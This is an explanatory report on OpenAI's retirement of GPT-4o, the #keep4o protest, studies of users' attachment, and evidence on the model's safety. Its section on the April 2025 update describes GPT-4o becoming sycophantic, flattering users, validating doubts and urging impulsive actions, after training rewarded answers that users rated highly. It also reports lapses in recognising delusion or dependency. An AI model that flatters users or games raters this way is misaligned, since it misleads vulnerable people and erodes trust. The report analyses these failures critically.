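# OpenAI's Retirement of GPT-4o and the #keep4o Backlash

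## How GPT-4o was withdrawn and the reasons OpenAI gave

GPT-4o is a large language model that OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because the model works with images and sound as well as text. It was ChatGPT's default, the model that answers unless the user picks another, until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. After loud complaints, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. A user campaign known by its hashtag, #keep4o, opposed the removal. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counted 641 days between release and retirement, 451 of them as the default. Leaving aside the model ChatGPT launched with, no other had been the default for so long.

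OpenAI offers its models in two places, ChatGPT and the API, which is the paid interface through which developers' software calls them. It can withdraw a model from one and keep it in the other, as it did with GPT-4o for most of a year. Deprecation is the notice that a model will be withdrawn, and retirement is the withdrawal itself, which OpenAI's developer pages call a shutdown. OpenAI does not always keep to this distinction, and its customer help pages use "deprecated" for the day GPT-4o was removed.

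The name "GPT-4o" also covered several successive versions of the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in August, September and November 2024 and in January, March and April 2025. When it released the first of these, OpenAI said it could not yet explain in detail how the new responses differed from the old ones. It reverted the update of 25 April 2025 four days later because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users instead of telling them what is accurate or good for them.

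Developers could avoid such changes by calling a snapshot, a dated version whose behaviour is fixed, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. They could also call chatgpt-4o-latest, the API name for the changing version that ChatGPT used. In March 2025 OpenAI planned to turn that month's version into a dated model within weeks, but Wu found that it had not done so by August 2026. The newest fixed snapshot therefore dates from November 2024 and is older than the GPT-4o that ChatGPT users were talking to in spring and summer 2025.

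### Removal and return, August 2025

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed eight older models from ChatGPT at once, including GPT-4o. Conversations begun with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there had been no deprecation period and that accounts lost the old models as soon as they gained GPT-5. Developers could still use the old models through the API.

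OpenAI wanted to simplify ChatGPT. It had offered a menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, but many users never switched from the default. GPT-5 was meant to select the right underlying model for each request automatically. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, defended the idea to The Verge in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (2025). He said users were "coming for a product, not a set of models" and had repeatedly told the company that they would love to have the choice made for them.

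On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". It reappeared for them over the following weekend behind a setting called "show legacy models", according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. On 12 August, OpenAI put it back in the ordinary menu for everyone on a paid plan. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* lists these plans as Plus ($20 a month), Pro ($200 a month), Team, Enterprise and Edu. The same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever deprecated GPT-4o.

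GPT-5 still answered unless a subscriber chose another model, so the word "default" in that headline can mislead. People on the free plan, who had been using GPT-4o a week earlier, did not get it back. The return was also provisional from the first day. How long it lasted would depend on usage, which OpenAI would measure among people who paid, knew GPT-4o was available and selected it from the menu.

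### Routing, September 2025

Users who selected GPT-4o soon could no longer be sure that it would answer. On 2 September, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon begin to automatically route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models work through a problem at length before replying, and OpenAI had found in tests that they follow its safety guidelines more consistently.

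Users noticed before the end of the month. Turley then published an explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced. The system might switch models mid-chat when the conversation turned to "sensitive and emotional topics". Switching happened message by message and was temporary, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. On 3 October OpenAI redirected these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, the quick everyday version of GPT-5, which it had updated to handle distress as well as the reasoning model did.

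This probably made little difference to people who used GPT-4o to write code or draft stories. But people who valued it as a confidant partly lost access to it four months before the full withdrawal, in the conversations where the choice of model mattered most to them.

### Retirement from ChatGPT, February 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. Altman had never specified how long "plenty of notice" would be, and users got fifteen days, whereas the previous August they had got no notice. But Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) noted that OpenAI had given notice in November for the GPT-5 models that left ChatGPT on the same day. Subscribers therefore had about three months to prepare for losing those models, but about two weeks for GPT-4o, the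 one model that had already caused an uproar.

According to OpenAI's help article *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, old conversations stayed in people's accounts, but newer models continued them. Individual subscribers lost GPT-4o on 13 February, while customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans kept it until 3 April 2026 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a user or an organisation has set up with its own instructions. ChatGPT's voice and image features did not change. OpenAI explained that these use separate models, though their base model is similar to GPT-4o's.

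### The API withdrawals

Dated snapshots of GPT-4o are still running in OpenAI's API in December 2026, contrary to the common belief that OpenAI shut the model down everywhere in February. OpenAI wrote in its January announcement that there were "no changes at this time" in the API.

The mistake is understandable. On 18 November 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest from the API on 17 February 2026, which turned out to be four days after GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported this under the headline *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, although only that one model name was being removed. Anyone who read that article in November and then saw the January news could easily conclude that GPT-4o would no longer be available at all.

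The error contains some truth, because chatgpt-4o-latest was the API model closest to what people had been using in ChatGPT, and no snapshot preserves its later behaviour. Willison guessed in August 2025 that a small but determined group might move to other companies' chat apps, which can offer GPT-4o through the API. After 17 February those apps could still offer GPT-4o, but only versions from 2024.

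*Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of API shutdowns, and a later revision of it list separate dates for the remaining versions. The days of notice below are calculated by subtracting those dates.

| What OpenAI withdrew | From | Notice | End | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (first removal) | ChatGPT | none | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
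| chatgpt-4o-latest | API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | API | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | API | 14 October 2026 | due 14 January 2027 | 92 |

The October shutdown appears to have gone ahead on schedule. Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era*, published four days later in the Brazilian magazine BIT, that OpenAI had switched off old versions of GPT-4 and o1 on 23 October. By November, OpenAI no longer listed the May 2024 snapshot among its upcoming shutdowns. The January date is still ahead, and was on the calendar in Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), published on 4 December. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own data, stop working on the same day as the snapshots they are based on. Several audio and transcription models with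 "gpt-4o" in their names are due to shut down in January and February 2027.

The last row of the table seems inconsistent with OpenAI's notice policy. OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. Three months was therefore enough for chatgpt-4o-latest, a chat variant, but the two remaining snapshots also got three months even though they appear to be generally available models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) noted the gap and found no reason for it in OpenAI's notice. The short notice is weak evidence that OpenAI was particularly worried about GPT-4o, because GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini received the same notice on the same day.

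A shutdown does not always end access completely. OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. This option is for companies with a sales contact and is hardly practical for individuals who want to keep talking to a chatbot.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

In its 29 January announcement, OpenAI first explained that it had brought GPT-4o back because some Plus and Pro subscribers preferred its conversational style and warmth and needed more time to switch to another model for important uses, such as coming up with creative ideas. It then gave three reasons for retiring GPT-4o.

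One reason OpenAI gave was that the replacement was ready. The company had used feedback about GPT-4o in making GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it described as having more personality and giving better support for creative work. Users could now pick a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. OpenAI offered no test of whether the new models could stand in for GPT-4o. It did not report, for instance, how many former GPT-4o users had tried the new settings and been content with them. In the same announcement, it conceded that personality and creativity needed further work and that its models still gave "overly cautious or preachy responses", which suggests that even OpenAI did not consider the match complete.

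OpenAI also cited low use, saying that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Altman had announced in August that usage would be the test for keeping the model. But OpenAI had taken GPT-4o away from free users, made another model the default for everyone else, and routed some of the most personal conversations to other models. Those decisions would have caused some decline even if nobody's preferences had changed.

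OpenAI's third reason was that retiring old models lets it concentrate on improving the ones most people use today. That is plausible for any company with many products, but OpenAI did not say how much computing or staff time GPT-4o required. It had been more specific in August 2025 about GPT-4.5, which it restricted to the Pro plan because the model used so many graphics processors. OpenAI also kept serving GPT-4o snapshots to developers after the February retirement, so it was still running some versions of the model.

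In its announcement, OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits over GPT-4o or any danger in the model. The closest it came was a passage about estimating users' ages and building a version of ChatGPT for adults, which concerned the product as a whole. Based on the announcement alone, any link between the retirement and the alleged harms is therefore an inference.

Some evidence for that inference comes from outside the announcement. The Wall Street Journal, as summarized in Sherwood News' *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control*, reported that OpenAI dropped GPT-4o because it had not managed to mitigate the model's potentially dangerous effects and wanted to move people to safer models. Shortly before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had itself acknowledged instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", a passage Willison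 quoted at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* also placed the first removal after public reports of psychotic episodes among users, although that order does not establish that the reports led to the removal.

OpenAI's handling of the API fits less well with a safety explanation. If the company thought GPT-4o too dangerous to offer, it could have used a clause in its own policy to withdraw the model from developers quickly, but it left the dated snapshots available for most of a year. It may have considered the risk specific to ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users and remembered conversations, or to the later versions available only in ChatGPT and through chatgpt-4o-latest. Safety probably played a part alongside falling use, but nobody outside the company can say how large a part.

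### What 0.1% of users amounts to

Most people who used ChatGPT in January 2026 could not have chosen GPT-4o because, as Thurrott pointed out, only paying subscribers had the menu for selecting a model. The share of those subscribers who chose GPT-4o is therefore a better measure of its popularity than the 0.1% figure.

OpenAI's announcement does not include the number needed to work this out, so suppose for illustration that 5% of users paid. Take a million users on a given day:

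- 0.1% of them, or 1,000 people, choose GPT-4o.
- 5% of them, or 50,000 people, pay and so could have chosen it.
- 1,000 out of 50,000 is 2%.

One paying user in fifty is still a small minority, but it is twenty times the published share. The share among paying users is the published share divided by the fraction of users who pay, so it would be 1% if 10% paid and 4% if 2.5% paid. This assumes that by "users" OpenAI meant everyone who used ChatGPT that day, which is the natural reading, though OpenAI didn't spell it out. Subscribers also probably open ChatGPT more often than other users do, so they would make up a larger part of any one day's users than of all accounts, which would lower the result somewhat.

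Unlike estimates of the share, published estimates of the number of people who chose GPT-4o have usually been too high. TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life* put the total at around 800,000 by applying the daily share of 0.1% to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day than over a week, so about 800,000 is the upper limit for the daily number. If, for illustration, 400 million people used ChatGPT on a typical day, then 400,000 of them chose GPT-4o.

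The weekly number would be higher, because some people use the model only on certain days. If 400,000 people chose it each day, and each person used it every other day on average, about 800,000 people would have used it over a week. TechRadar's total could therefore be about right for a week, even though its calculation is wrong. OpenAI's announcement did not include its daily user count or how often the same people returned to GPT-4o, so an exact figure is not possible. Hundreds of thousands is a reasonable guess.

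## What users said and how many were attached

Hundreds of thousands of people may still have been choosing GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it, but that number does not measure how many were attached to it or how they were attached. Most of the evidence on attachment comes from posts on X, formerly Twitter, with the #keep4o hashtag. The posts are a good record of what the campaigners valued and demanded, but it is hard to tell from them how many other users felt the same.

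### Two kinds of dependence

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first wave of protest. Lai used X's search tool to collect 1,482 English #keep4o posts from 381 accounts. The posts date from 6 to 14 August 2025, which covers both GPT-4o's first removal and its return. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten codes applied, such as "companionship attribution" or "productivity boost".

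Lai sorted the results into two kinds of dependence. About 27% of posts (402) expressed relational attachment, a user's bond with a model as a companion, friend or source of comfort. About 13% (192) expressed instrumental dependency, which is reliance on a particular model because the user has built work or routines around how it behaves. Nearly six in ten posts received none of the ten codes.

One user had a companion called Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The ChatGPT app and the old conversations were still there, but to this user Rui existed only in GPT-4o. Another user, who ran a creative business, called the sudden loss of the model "a huge blow to business" and also described GPT-4o as a "partner". Of the 192 posts that expressed instrumental dependence, 93 also expressed relational attachment.

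The 13% figure probably overstates how many posts were about work. Only 55 posts, fewer than 4%, received the productivity code, and one received the code for relying on the model to make decisions. At least 136 of the 192 posts must therefore have qualified through another code, most likely "personal relevance", which Lai defined in terms of confidence, validation and feeling understood. The codebook cannot confirm this because its groupings do not reproduce the headline totals. It places "parasocial bonding", a one-sided emotional connection, under instrumental dependency, but that code alone covers 325 posts, more than the 192 reported for the whole category.

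The relational figure is also a share of posts rather than people, so a few very attached users could have raised it considerably. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and one account wrote 79 posts, while more than half of the accounts posted only once.

### Whether losing the choice drove the protest

Lai also asked why so many separate disappointments turned into a campaign. Some users seemed to resent having no say as much as they missed the model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote, calling this a basic right.

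To test the idea, Lai ran an automated search of the posts for two sets of phrases. The first set described lost choice, ranging from sudden change ("without warning") to removal of choice ("can't choose") to coercion ("forced"). The second set captured rights-based protest, with words such as "rights", "democracy" and "consent". Rights-based protest appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the others, a risk ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). It appeared in 51.6% of posts with coercive wording. Lai found no clear link between lost choice and the language of grief or betrayal.

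In the paper's abstract, Lai called the loss of choice "a key catalyst" that turned individual grievances into collective protest. The Decoder reported this as the key driver of the campaign. But the results show only associations, which is how Lai describes them in the methods section.

Every post in the study carried the campaign's hashtag, and OpenAI had removed the model without asking any of the people who wrote them. Lai could therefore compare only different ways of wording a complaint, not people who lost the choice with people who kept it, or protesters with people who stayed quiet. Someone who writes that OpenAI "forced" a model on users and that users have a right to choose may be making the same point twice. Lai tried to keep coercive wording separate from rights language, but gives "removed without consent" as an example of the first and "consent" as an example of the second,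 so the categories themselves may overlap somewhat.

The numbers are also small: the 51.6% rate is 16 of the 31 coercive posts. Judging from the published percentages, about 83 posts mentioned lost choice in any form, and 23 of those contained rights language. Without the coercive posts, only 7 of the remaining 52 contained it. That is about 13%, slightly below the rate among posts that did not mention lost choice. The association therefore depends on 31 posts, many of which could have come from a few busy accounts.

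The automatic search also missed about nine in ten of the posts that human readers judged to be about lost choice. As a result, roughly 600 of these posts were in the comparison group, which was supposed to contain only posts that did not mention lost choice. The researchers had already labelled every post by hand, so a comparison using those labels would be more informative.

Losing the ability to choose may still have mattered a great deal, as many users said it did. Psychologists have long studied reactance, the tendency to push back when someone takes away a freedom. Lai's quotations support loss of choice as an explanation better than the risk ratio does.

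### What the campaigners asked for

Wu followed the hashtag for much longer, from August 2025 through March 2026, and in 38 languages. Wu collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, excluding replies, reposts and quote posts. Posting surged in August and peaked around the February retirement. The two weeks' notice evidently did not prevent a bigger protest, though users also had less reason this time to expect the model back.

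Wu wrote definitions for each category and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, apply them. After excluding posts too fragmentary to interpret, Wu had 57,419 codable ones. Nearly half of these (27,560) made a definite claim, and a post could make more than one:

- 46% asked for accountability, for example that OpenAI explain its decisions or respond to users' concerns.
- 42% asked OpenAI to restore or maintain access to GPT-4o.
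- 21% objected to interventions in how the model behaved, including routing.
- 20% wanted more control over which model they used.
- 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy.

Users asked only for access in 5,132 posts and made other claims without asking for access in 15,947. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the campaign had also become about how the company treats its customers.

Wu separately coded the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o. The most common was trust and relational continuity, which covers emotional support, companionship and grief at losing an established bond. It appeared in 8,403 posts, or 37% of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason, but 14.6% of all codable posts, because most posts gave no reason.

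Both percentages are correct. Campaigners mentioned a bond 37% of the time when they explained themselves, and this reason appeared in 14.6% of the campaign's posts overall. Neither figure is the share of campaigners who were attached, because accounts averaged about ten posts each and an attached person can write a post that only asks people to sign a petition.

Lai's 27% and Wu's 14.6% also don't show that attachment faded after the first week, because Lai counted any expression of attachment, whereas Wu counted it only when it was given as a reason for keeping the model. The two studies agree that instrumental dependency and attachment overlapped. Wu's closest category to instrumental dependency, personalized support and collaborative history, appeared in 2,597 posts, and 63% of those also cited trust and relational continuity.

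Wu has not finished checking the coding, and the checks so far cover only the reasons, not the claims. Five language models and one person recoded the reasons in a sample of 200 posts. Wu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. For trust and relational continuity, kappa between the person and the majority of the models was 0.62, which is respectable but leaves plenty of disagreement. Better coding is unlikely to make compensation a leading demand, but it could reverse the order of accountability and access.

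### Japanese and English reactions

English-language studies may miss some of the strongest attachment. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025. More than 90% came from X and the rest from Reddit and YouTube. Naito searched for terms such as "4o", so posts without the campaign's hashtag could be included. Naito and a version of GPT-5 independently sorted each post into one of six categories, and Naito settled the disagreements.

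Emotional attachment was the main category for 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38%). Japanese users wrote mostly about loss and grief. English posts contained more insults and more criticism of OpenAI's decisions, and nearly a third were jokes, memes or other posts that fitted no category.

Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that people in Japan tend to define themselves more through their relationships. But the study did not measure that, and the posts may have come from different kinds of users. Naito also assigned posts with an ambiguous emotional tone to the category with "stronger emotional nuance", which probably raised the Japanese figure because such posts were more common in Japanese.

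The coding was also less consistent than it appears. Naito reports a kappa of 0.82 but also 27 disagreements in 150 posts, or 82% agreement. Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, it must be below 0.82, and is probably about 0.7, judging by the category totals. Even so, about 30 of the 58 Japanese attachment posts would have to be misclassified for the difference to disappear. The gap in these posts is probably real, though its size and cause are uncertain.

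### How common attachment is

People who post about losing a model mostly cared about it. Users who moved to GPT-5 without much thought had no reason to join a campaign, so they do not appear in Lai's or Wu's data. Researchers would need usage data or surveys of representative samples to measure how common dependence is among users in general.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates from usage data that about 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". OpenAI wanted to distinguish healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

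| Source | Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Naito | 78% | Japanese posts about GPT-4o's removal |
| Naito | 38% | English posts about GPT-4o's removal |
| Lai | 27% | English #keep4o posts, August 2025 |
| Wu | 14.6% | Codable #keep4o posts, August 2025 to March 2026 |
| OpenAI | 0.15% | ChatGPT users active in a given week |

OpenAI's share of 0.15% would amount to 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) converts a related OpenAI estimate, that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, into about 490,000 people. That implies 700 million weekly users, of whom 0.15% would be just over a million.

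The 0.15% estimate covers everyone on ChatGPT, and by October 2025 most of them could not select GPT-4o. The estimate is similar to the 0.1% of users who chose GPT-4o each day, but this is no evidence that the two groups were the same people. The share of GPT-4o users who were attached could be far higher than 0.15%, since people who liked the model's warmth had the most reason to select it.

Rare conditions are also hard to count. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, false positives alone would produce a rate of 0.1%, two thirds of the published estimate. The system could also miss people whose attachment doesn't show in their messages. OpenAI acknowledged the problem of false positives and warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

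The available surveys concern AI in general rather than GPT-4o. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of American adult internet users had used AI chatbots for at least one companion-type purpose in the previous six months. Using a chatbot for company does not necessarily mean becoming attached to it. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) described a US and UK survey by the independent researcher Walter Pasquarelli, in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate.

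A few percent of adults might therefore feel some bond with an AI, while a much smaller group shows the pattern that worries OpenAI. The two results are compatible because their thresholds differ.

Attachment also appears to have been growing well before the campaign. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of topics on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, found posts about therapy and emotional attachment as early as March 2023. These became much more common after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The timing is consistent with GPT-4o encouraging attachment, but other changes in ChatGPT or in who was using it could also explain the increase. Therapy and companionship mostly attracted different users. About 2,050 posted about therapy and 2,670 about companionship, but only 446 posted about both.

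### The objection to being called addicted

Many campaigners considered talk of dependence insulting. In Wu's collection, 3,563 posts, or 13% of those making a claim, objected to stigma, including descriptions of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional. The movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), issued three days before the retirement, rejected both labels and argued that OpenAI had encouraged the bond. On the day GPT-4o launched, Altman had posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. The campaigners believed OpenAI began calling such feelings unhealthy only once it wanted to withdraw the model.

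They also argued that many disabled and neurodivergent people used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. A petition, *Destigmatize “AI Psychosis” Narrative & Delegitimize Its Moral Panic*, accused OpenAI of presenting a cost-cutting measure as a moral one and of treating users' grief as mental illness. Remarks by OpenAI staff added to the anger. Wu documents that in November 2025 an employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it "dies soon".

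The campaigners are right that grief is not a symptom of addiction. In The Star's *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026), a BBC reporter heard from 41 people mourning GPT-4o, most of whom saw it as a friend or confidant rather than a lover. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, compared the loss to that of a pet or a friend and called the grief normal. Lai's 27% is not an addiction rate, even for the people who wrote the posts. OpenAI's description of concerning use also involves harm to the rest of someone's life, and a post calling GPT-4o a friend is not evidence of that harm.

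Stigma can also make real problems harder to find. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term AI companion users recruited from Reddit communities. They argue that when other people treat attachment as embarrassing, users find it harder to describe their distress as a legitimate harm. If so, some people whose attachment is hurting them will keep quiet about it, in surveys as well as in public.

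The campaigners' evidence that GPT-4o was good for its users is weaker. The #keep4o movement cited a community-led survey of 604 people, in which 75% said the model had increased their human connections. Among those who used it as an accessibility aid, 47% said their therapists viewed this positively. But campaigners helped run the survey while campaigning to save the model, and the therapists' opinions are second-hand. The movement also claimed that Lai had established a "neurological" form of bereavement, although Lai only analysed posts.

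Other research on chatbots and well-being has had mixed results. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* summarized studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which found that most people do not form emotional relationships with ChatGPT. Among the minority who do, heavy use was correlated with loneliness, less socializing and emotional dependence. The correlation does not show whether heavy use makes people lonelier or lonely people use chatbots more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness or had no measurable effect on emotional dependence. Many campaigners may be right that GPT-4o helped them, even if it harmed some other users.

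## Evidence on whether GPT-4o was unsafe

OpenAI has admitted one serious fault in GPT-4o, the sycophantic update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days. It is harder to establish whether the versions before and after that update were also unsafe. OpenAI's account of the failure offers some clues, and researchers have since compared GPT-4o with later models. Families who blame the model for deaths and breakdowns are suing the company.

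### How the April 2025 update went wrong

OpenAI first explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

To update a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI first trains it to imitate good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. How OpenAI weights these signals strongly affects the finished model's behaviour.

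The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes they together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan, and a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal while a flattering one scores 6. On users' ratings, the frank answer scores 5 and the flattering one scores 9.

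- If only the primary signal counts, the frank answer wins by 8 to 6.
- If users' ratings make up 40% of the score, the frank answer gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8, and the flattering one gets 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2.

Training now favours flattery, although the primary reward signal still ranks the frank answer higher. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem that a model can learn to exploit its human raters' quirks, making its answers look better without improving them.

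OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Its safety tests covered questions about suicide and health, but focused mostly on malicious users.

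The test results were favourable, but a few experts were uneasy about the update. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT gives the model, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering people, the faulty model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and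 emotional over-reliance.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. In its first post, the company had said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several default personalities.

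### What the rollback left open

Rolling back the bad update did not show that the version OpenAI restored was safe. OpenAI described that version as "more balanced" but did not publish a sycophancy score for it. The release process had no sycophancy test before May 2025, so the restored version had been released without passing one. OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the concern was older than the update.

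OpenAI also conceded that it had not focused on people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it said had been less common a year earlier. Those users stayed with GPT-4o for at least three more months, so some of the lapses OpenAI admitted in August may have occurred after the rollback.

This evidence does not show how often the restored model behaved badly. It could be less sycophantic than the April update and still too sycophantic for someone who is losing touch with reality. To find out, researchers would have to test the versions that ChatGPT served in 2025, which developers can no longer access.

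### A comparison with newer models

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the complaint that newer models felt cold. A clinical psychologist wrote ten user messages for each of 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six with the AI as a companion. The fictional users included a lonely retiree who grows dependent on the AI and a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. The researchers ran every script five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini (a small reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini (the smallest GPT-5 model they tested), which produced 2,100 replies. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures.

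| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |
| Weighted overall score | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

If the models did not differ in empathy, the probability of seeing differences at least this large would be 0.115. This p-value is too high to count as evidence of a difference by the usual standard of 0.05. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but more willing to give advice that, under the rubric, should come from a professional. The overall score, in which crisis detection has the most weight, did not differ detectably between models.

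GPT-4o's average scores obscure sharp drops within some conversations. In the self-harm script, its crisis-detection score fell to 3.6 early on, while the teenager was describing the problem, whereas GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In the script with the lonely retiree, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 in the first reply to 4 in the eighth, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10. But GPT-4o did better than GPT-5-mini in a script about panic attacks, scoring 9.68 for advice safety compared with 7.64.

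This is the best evidence so far that GPT-4o could miss signs of danger that a later model caught, although it comes from only 14 scripts. Repeating a script shows how much a model's answers vary, but little about how the model would handle other situations.

### Whether empathy really stayed the same

Keeman and Keeman conclude that empathy did not change, but their data cannot establish this. A test may find no difference because it is too weak to detect one. To show that two models are equally empathetic, researchers would have to decide the smallest difference that would matter and then show that the true difference is smaller.

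The published figures allow a rough version of that check. GPT-5-mini scored 0.10 points higher than GPT-4o. If the conversations are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 points lower to 0.33 points higher, so GPT-4o seems unlikely to have a large advantage on this scale. In the mental-health scripts alone, empathy scores did differ (p = 0.023), and the newer models scored higher. That also counts against the users' complaint, though the gap was only about a tenth of a point.

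But the judge scored how well a reply recognised and validated feelings, while users may have missed GPT-4o's humour, its phrasing or its familiarity with them. All three models also had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which leaves little room to separate a good reply from a remarkable one. The researchers instructed every model to "be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations", which probably made the models sound more alike. Keeman and Keeman acknowledge that nobody checked the scores against human ratings, and they cite research in which apologetic wording strongly swayed automated judges.

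The choice of models is a bigger problem. The study tested the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which predates every version ChatGPT users talked to in 2025. It compared that snapshot with GPT-5-mini, which was not the replacement most campaigners had in mind, since OpenAI moved its paying users to full-size GPT-5 models. Neither result therefore transfers directly to what subscribers lost in February 2026.

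A ten-message script also cannot reproduce a relationship that has lasted months. The scripted user sends the same next message regardless of the model's last reply, and has no shared history with the model. Many #keep4o users were mourning the loss of such a history. The risk of a model slowly reinforcing someone's delusions is hard to detect in ten messages, and none of the six measures directly tested sycophancy.

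Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remembered GPT-4o's occasional brilliant replies and forgot the mediocre ones. This is possible, but o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it inspired no comparable campaign. Keeman and Keeman respond that o4-mini was mainly a model for developers. It was also available in ChatGPT, though far fewer people would have used it there than the default model.

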